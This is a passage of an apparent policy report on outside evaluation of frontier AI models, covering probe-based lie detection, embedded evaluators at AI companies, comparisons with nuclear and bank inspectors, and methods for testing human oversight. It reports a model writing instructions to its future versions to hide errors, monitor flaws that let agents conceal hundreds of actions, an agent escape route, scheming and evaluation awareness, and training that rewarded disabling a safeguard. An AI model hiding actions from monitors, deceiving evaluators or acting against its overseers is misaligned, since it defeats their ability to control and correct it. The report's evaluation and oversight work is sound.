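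Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the developer's own testers can. More generally, it wants outsiders to have the same access as internal testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

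Apollo's argument is persuasive because the developers' own experiments support it, although Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from wider access. It is strongest for deception, where a model's behaviour may depend on whether it expects anyone to notice. It doesn't apply to a simple credit-scoring model, which can't reason about being tested, though a dishonest developer could still make one appear fair by treating an auditor's test cases differently.

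### How well white-box methods work today

White-box access lets evaluators look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe, a small model that reads a larger model's activations, to predict whether the larger model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain information that could distinguish the two. But the model may not act on that information, so evaluators would still need to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

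Goyal and colleagues measured how much internal access helps with three auditing tasks. For lie detection, they trained probes on four open-weight language models, which anyone can download and inspect. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions directed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and answer but not the instructions, and classified whether the answer was a lie.

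They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples but no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With only 100 examples and activations from one layer of the model (one stage of its computation), they averaged 0.92. With 3,000 examples and activations from one layer, they reached 0.98. Further layers added little, so evaluators may gain most of the benefit without seeing everything inside a model.

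The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probe would pick the lie out of a pair about two times in three. When the lie involved models changing their usual answer under pressure to prevent harm, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models. More training examples often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

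This is a serious limitation, because an evaluator looking for deception in a new model doesn't know what form it will take. A probe that finds nothing may have been trained to detect the wrong kind of lie. Better probes might do better, so the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what white-box methods can detect. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. But much of the evidence comes from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

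White-box access also helped against a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues simulated one that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, as a lender might answer a test application with its decision on a similar applicant. They used 1,500 small models that sorted cases into two classes. Probes for this substitution scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, when they had only the models' final answers. Access to the models' internals raised the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable but suggests that internal data is harder to fake convincingly than an answer.

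Internal access helped much less with detecting unequal treatment. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,650 small models and estimated the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing more cases reduced the error in these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them, while deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is already visible in the outputs, so a regulator looking for discrimination at the bank in the earlier example should ask for thousands of loan decisions before it asks for the model's weights.

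White-box methods are currently better at showing that a test result is unreliable than at proving that a model is honest. They justify giving outsiders deeper access, but a regulator shouldn't treat a probe that finds no problem as proof of safety.

### Developers' objections and the proposed answers

Developers worry most about losing the weights, because a stolen copy can't be recalled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report by think tank researchers Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. The concern about theft is reasonable, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

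Evaluators rarely need their own copy of the weights. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators request activations or run approved experiments through a controlled interface. Evaluators can also work at the company's offices, on monitored computers or in a secure room from which they can't remove files. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets.

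Better technology may eventually reduce the need to travel. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running tests on hardware that protects the model while it is in use, with an interface that releases selected measurements but not the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have helped test a related system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can use them reliably on a large scale.

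Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators can remember what they learn. Even the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Developers can limit these risks by showing each evaluator only what they need to see and requiring them to sign confidentiality agreements.

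Those agreements can also stop evaluators from reporting what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. A developer should be able to remove a secret from a report, but that doesn't require a veto over the whole report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

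User privacy is the strongest objection to sharing logs, because users haven't agreed to let an outsider read their conversations. But many questions can be answered without reading them. For example, an evaluator needs only the times and decisions to measure how often people approve an agent's requests within two seconds. For questions about content, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust that system's accuracy, so someone with permission to see the originals should check a sample.

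Outside evaluation also takes staff time and can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests can take substantial time and computing power. During a 20-day evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the work and using standard terms to avoid long negotiations. Developers can also grant access in stages, starting with black-box tests and going deeper when the model is riskier or the first results are worrying. This saves effort, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass the first stage, so good results shouldn't automatically end the evaluation.

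The Frontier Model Forum also wants outside experts to show, before they receive sensitive information, that they can protect it. This is sensible, but a developer that vets its own evaluators could exclude its critics. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, which could make vetting less dependent on individual developers.

Together, these answers deal reasonably well with the objections to on-site and controlled access. They are less convincing against the objections to handing over the weights, which should require a specific reason.

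### People and computing power

A regulator needs more specialists and computing power as its access deepens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people have both skill in testing models and knowledge of a particular danger, such as biological weapons. A regulator also has to compete with AI companies to hire them.

The amount of data can also be a problem. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer computes 8,000 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes each. If a regulator runs 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, saving all the activations would take about 128 terabytes. Saving only one layer would take 1.6 terabytes. For the lie-detection task that Goyal and colleagues studied, one layer would have kept most of the benefit, but a regulator needs specialists to know which layer to save for a different task.

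Goyal and colleagues found that giving the auditor more computing power made little difference to lie detection. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, which had at most 30,000 adjustable numbers in that task. Running the model under test takes far more computing power, so the finding doesn't show that regulators can manage with ordinary computers. *AI Integrity* warns that comprehensive audits are expensive because the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers.

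Even experienced evaluators can lack the resources for the most demanding tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change its final tests. But the reviewers still depended on OpenAI to run the experiments, as would a regulator without its own specialists and computers, even if it had a legal right to the weights.

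## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its staff, records and unreleased models. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give them access much earlier. The contracts that followed are a first indication of what a company will agree to when no law compels it.

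### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for bringing evaluators in earlier, partly because staff at an AI company often run a model long before the public can. The model may therefore do damage before any outsider has tested it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from an internal test. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model in use, and nobody can learn about those by questioning the model.

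Scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may be easier to detect during training than afterward. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators can detect a scheming model unless it both chooses its moments well enough never to misbehave visibly under supervision and reasons in ways people can't follow. A finished model might meet both conditions, but halfway through training it might still scheme clumsily or write its plans in plain words. A copy saved at that stage, called a checkpoint, could therefore reveal evidence of scheming that the final version doesn't.

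OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The developer's own repairs can make such behaviour harder to find. If engineers notice a model reasoning about how to fool its graders, they might train it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each repair is sensible, but after several of them the reasoning looks fine when the model may only have stopped writing about its plans. Someone who tests only the final model can't tell whether any repairs were made. Apollo wants developers to record what they noticed and what they changed, and to show the record to an outside reviewer.

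Developers monitor their own training runs, but Apollo argues that they mostly look for faults that would hurt the product, and that outsiders have little reason to trust a reassuring result they can't check. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, though it says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet found a model with stable hidden aims in ordinary use, so nobody knows exactly what to test for. The assessments still seem worth trying, especially since they can run alongside training and need not delay a release.

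### From a pledge to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to control the pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the commitment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promise as one of "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment.

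A second, weaker commitment followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic then chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its embedded evaluator.

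OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internals | Monitor training runs and help to correct faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
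| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the second part was only a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests measure behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for outputs that score well.)

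OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that this is plausible but points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The difference between the accord and the pledge matters because a fairly narrow contract can count as an independent assessment of safety controls, while employee-like access requires much more. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet the pledge.

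In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Reuters story *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published in The Straits Times, reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to escape their restrictions and act with the user's full permissions.

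Two people found this weakness in three weeks. Black-box testing would probably have missed it because it was in the monitoring system, not in a model's answers. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public has only the company's assurance that they worked.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot concerns what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, and the pilot tests versions of them at OpenAI:

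1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. People would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The last claim supports the others. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, internal records with no sign of subversion would be much weaker evidence for the third claim. A model's awareness that it is being evaluated similarly weakens the evidence for the second claim.

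To assess the first claim, Apollo is due to see training data, the code behind it, and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. It can also read the reasoning that models wrote during reinforcement learning, see the rewards they received, and send its own questions to checkpoints. Suppose a model had to speed up a program and did so by switching off a safety check. If the records show it received full reward, training encouraged the behaviour, whatever OpenAI's written policy was. An evaluator with only the finished model might notice the behaviour but couldn't trace it to that reward.

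Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on, which limits what it can conclude, especially about internal use. If a model attempted subversion five times in a year, at unrelated moments, an evaluator who saw complete records for only one month would miss all five attempts about 65% of the time, because (11/12)⁵ is about 0.65. Apollo could then truthfully report that it found no attempts, but that would be weak evidence about the year as a whole.

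OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo may struggle to prove a breach if it can't see what OpenAI withheld.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from either report, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

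In the example of the program with the safety check, OpenAI might consider the training task a trade secret and ask Apollo to remove the description. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that training rewarded a model for disabling a safeguard. It could also tell readers that OpenAI had part of the evidence removed and explain how this affects how well they can assess the finding. Readers would then know that they had to trust Apollo's judgement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

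The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer mentioned, for example, that nobody read the monitoring alerts for two weeks in August, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from records of when staff opened the alerts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule is fair in that a passing remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over information that rarely appears in documents.

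These terms are still better than those of the summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They had no right to disclose the redactions independently. Both said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's evaluation is more transparent in this respect.

### How the terms compare with employee access

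An OpenAI researcher who wants to understand a strange result can ask whoever worked on it. Apollo's staff can suggest names but may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She added that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

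OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

Some of this defence is reasonable. Large companies don't let every employee read everything, and no employee has Apollo's right to publish conclusions about the company. An evaluator testing one well-defined claim may also learn more from complete records on that claim than from general access to the company. But the pledge was for employee-like access, and two of the chosen evaluators have described something else. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.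 METR had argued in October that an evaluator should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's pilot. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed it, and that Apollo might not be able to determine whether models act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of the training of one model. An OpenAI technical employee replied that this "part" was the full training run of a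 frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded on 3 December by affirming the company's commitment to safety.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A complete run would provide a great deal of evidence about whether that run encouraged subversion, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's other models behave when staff use them, which the third claim also covers. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the planned assessment. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo had secured the right to discuss the limits of its access.

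### Secrets and the control of publication

Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own computers and limit how much data leaves them. Confidentiality agreements are still the usual protection for methods that an evaluator could remember. Apollo notes that financial auditors and chip factories already handle other companies' secrets.

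Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. If it found that the internal model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, Transluce would have to leave this out of its public report. The fear of leaks is a weak justification for this restriction. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so they particularly need on-site evaluators to learn about internal ones.

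Transluce can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn of a serious problem even if the public doesn't. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and a regulator would not automatically see the report. Transluce will also publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

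### Payment and commercial ties

Transluce is charging no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and desks. The lack of a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides how much access Transluce gets, and Transluce hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it.

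Goodfire is more like a contractor. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, although it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Refusing an offer of that size is some evidence of independence, but a company that helps repair a training run shouldn't also certify that the run is safe.

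Anthropic's choice of Faculty raises a similar question. Accenture, which owns Faculty, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Faculty's evaluators may be honest, but any damaging report they wrote would be about a business partner of their parent company.

Disclosure and recusal help with some of these conflicts. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules work well when an employee owns shares, but less well when an evaluator depends on the same few developers for its next project, because that affects all its staff.

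Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers and can set different terms for each organisation. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI, like any developer that vets its evaluators, could use this screening to exclude critics, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

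### The dismissed employees

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge, which Korbak called an "overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

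The timing and the employees' account don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company may also have to discipline people who disclose secrets without permission, even to an evaluator under contract. But whatever the reason, an engineer who believes someone was fired for talking to evaluators will probably say less, including in an approved interview. Evaluators could then lose useful information even if OpenAI never refuses a request.

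### Contracted evaluators and public inspectors

Inspectors also work on site in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. These arrangements differ from OpenAI's mainly in who holds the power.

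| | Evaluators at OpenAI | Resident nuclear inspectors | On-site bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | OpenAI chooses the organisations and can reject some staff | The NRC | The OCC |
| Who pays | Depends on the contract; Transluce takes no fee | The NRC, mostly from fees on the industry | The OCC, from fees on banks |
| What access they can compel | Only what OpenAI has agreed to | Access to the plant, under federal rules | All the bank's affairs, including questioning officers under oath |
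| Who can order a halt | OpenAI | The NRC | The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |
| What the public sees | The evaluator's report, after any redactions | Most inspection reports | Very little, since examination findings are confidential |

The regulated companies pay much of the cost in all three cases. The important difference is that a power plant can't choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector, or end the arrangement after a bad report. Apollo compares well only on publication, because a bank examiner who finds a serious weakness normally can't tell the public.

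NRC rules have long required plants to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to security and safety checks. They also generally forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. This is close to what Altman promised, and it shows that employee-level access can work at a dangerous and heavily guarded site. The comparison isn't exact, because what an evaluator learns about training at an AI company can be worth a great deal to a competitor, which is less true of what an inspector learns at a reactor.

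The power to halt operations is just as important. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after receiving a report that control-room operators, who provided the human oversight of the reactor, had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not begin to restart until 1989. The NRC already had resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, but their presence had not been enough to expose the problem, which suggests that inspectors also need to hear from people the company didn't select.

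None of OpenAI's evaluators has announced a power to stop a training run. If METR found a serious fault, it could tell OpenAI and eventually the public, but OpenAI would decide whether to continue. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Governments have other means of oversight, including lawsuits and the European Commission's powers described earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators, and the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A court can compel a company to produce records, but usually long after the event.

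Legislation could require on-site evaluation. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay, which sets out five elements he wants in AI law. A public agency would still have to find people able to do the work, and it might well hire the same organisations. But it could choose them, pay them and receive their full reports, which would remove much of the developer's control without requiring hundreds of new civil servants.

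A regulator may not use the legal power it has. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for a safety inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

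Bank supervisors have had a similar problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also placed examiners inside banks, and a 2009 review for it by the finance professor David Beim found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed had seen colleagues begin to adopt a bank's outlook within three weeks of starting the job, a much shorter time than the four months Apollo's team will spend inside OpenAI.

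Regulators limit this risk by rotating inspectors and restricting where they can work next. The NRC has normally capped an inspector's stay at one plant at seven years, and federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. Rotation would be harder at AI companies because few people have the skills and many of them already know one another. Having two organisations examine the same training run might work better, since each would have a reason to notice what the other missed.

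## How an inspector could test whether human oversight works

Suppose an inspector asks the bank in the earlier example to prove that its loan officers oversee the scoring system. The bank produces a policy that an officer must review every refusal, the officer's name and training record, and a log of 10,000 refusals that the officer confirmed. These documents show that the bank wrote a rule, gave someone the job and had someone click "confirm", but they don't show whether the officer read any of the files.

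A named overseer also gives the company someone to blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so its users would have had to reject 24 matches for every one they accepted.

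To learn what overseers do when the system is wrong, the inspector should first ask the company for a claim specific enough to test. (Apollo Research recommends that AI developers let third parties assess their training runs or verify their safety claims.) The bank might claim that its officers catch at least 90% of refusals based on a misread payslip. Many oversight policies set no such goal. Green notes that Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing provided the scores did not alter their decisions. A score that can't alter any decision is useless, and nobody could test whether judges were overseeing it well.

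### What to measure

The most direct evidence of whether oversight works is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer rejects. The inspector also has to count how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejects, because anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more often. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations, while another catches 95% and wrongly rejects 30%. Psychologists compare such people using d′, which is z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The first reviewer scores 2.9 and the second 2.2, so the first is better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, despite the lower catch rate.

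An inspector can more easily collect the number of requests each reviewer handles per hour and the seconds spent on each decision. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read, so a reviewer who usually answers in two seconds can't be reading it. A long delay doesn't establish that oversight is good, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

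The inspector should compare these figures at the start and end of a shift. The EU limits airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, but the evidence for that limit is thin. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory test in which 71 professional screeners kept up their performance for an hour, although those who had no breaks reported more distress. It also cites an airport study in which the catch rate fell by two percentage points during a session, but only when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. A company that doesn't report fatigue and workload together may miss this kind of effect.

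When a harmful action gets past the reviewer, the inspector also needs to measure how long it takes a person to notice and how long it then takes to stop the system. Suppose an agent makes six improper payments a minute, staff notice after 20 minutes, and stopping it takes another five. The agent will have made 150 improper payments. Halving the time to notice would prevent 60 of them, while halving the time to stop would prevent only 15.

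An inspector can measure both times with an unannounced drill, in which a test agent starts sending payments to an account the inspector controls. The slowest results matter most. If staff notice 19 drills within two minutes and the twentieth after eight hours, the average is about 26 minutes, which is far from every actual result. The inspector should also check that the stop command halts any other agents the test agent has passed work to.

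Finally, the inspector can send an approval request at 3 a.m. and arrange for nobody to answer it. If the system goes ahead when the time limit expires, it can act without human approval whenever nobody responds.

Each measure needs different records, and the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems would supply only some of them.

| Measure | What the inspector needs | Would the required logs supply it? |
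|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false refusals | Permission to plant cases, or full results of the company's own tests | No |
| Requests per reviewer per hour | Time of each request and the reviewer's identity | Partly; most systems needn't record who reviewed a case |
| Seconds per decision | Times when the request appeared and when the person answered | Not necessarily |
| Change over a shift | The records above, plus staff rotas | No |
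| Time from harmful action to notice | Time of the action, and when a person first opened an alert | Probably the action, but not the notice |
| Time from notice to stop | Time of the stop command and of the system's last action | Probably the last action, if the system logs its actions |
| Result when nobody responds | Records of expired requests, and a drill | Partly |

AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. An inspector could then count how often officers overrule the system, but could not tell from those records alone how often they should have.

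### Planted threats in airport baggage

The planted-case method is older than computerised baggage screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use the method routinely and call it threat image projection. They need it because real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one.

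Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. The airport kept two libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images each, showing bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. It replaced at least 10% of the images every year.
2. As passengers' bags went through the machine, software added a threat to 2.9% of the X-ray images, at a random position.
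3. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether it had planted one.
4. If it had, the screener examined the same bag again without the added image. If it hadn't, staff searched the bag.
5. The system recorded each planted threat as caught or missed, and each screener's catch rate could then be calculated over a period such as six months.

Under EU rules, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum must have extra training and pass a test before screening bags again.

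An inspector could test the bank in much the same way, by writing fictional applications, some with an error that an officer ought to catch, and deciding beforehand what counts as catching it. The bank would add the applications at random to different officers' queues at different hours. If an officer confirmed a wrong refusal, the software would record a miss and send no letter. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same method, with one planted command per person.

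Some discrimination is visible only in the totals, so planted applications can't test whether anyone would notice it. To test that, the inspector could give the bank's compliance team a month of invented figures that show a gap between two groups, and see whether the team reports it.

### What the airport scores are worth

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to measure one screener's skill. Some planted threats are much easier to see than others, so a score based on a few of them depends heavily on luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

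About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average over the four years, and reaching 0.9 took 481. By the last six months, average catch rates had risen above 90% and screeners' scores had become so similar that reaching 0.8 took 324 images. About 82% of screeners had not seen that many.

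The researchers then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. The scores therefore help identify better screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch, because the catch rate on planted images was higher than 79%.

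One reason may be that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when the threat was in a bag. An inspector who plants errors in loan files should likewise put them where real ones occur.

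Planting test cases also changes how often reviewers miss them, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In an experiment with simulated surveillance video described by Carnegie Mellon University, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Airports benefit from this effect because they plant images all year. An inspector who plants many cases for one week may measure vigilance that disappears when the inspection ends.

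The inspector could plant cases less often, but the test would take longer. At one planted case per 1,000 requests, 100 cases require 100,000 requests. Twenty reviewers who each handle 120 requests an hour would need about 42 hours each, or roughly a working week. The more realistic result seems worth the extra time.

### How many planted cases are enough

If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted cases, their true catch rate may not be 90%. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n cases, the 95% interval is

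(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A bank whose officers caught 90 of 100 planted cases has good evidence that they catch more than 80%, but it has not established that they catch at least 90%. This assumes that the planted cases are a random sample of the errors that matter and that each result is independent. If half of the cases use the same trick, the uncertainty is greater.

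Comparing two parts of a shift takes more cases. Suppose officers catch 47 of 50 in the morning and 43 of 50 in the afternoon. A drop from 94% to 86% would be worrying, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the inspector would need about 220 cases in each half of the shift.

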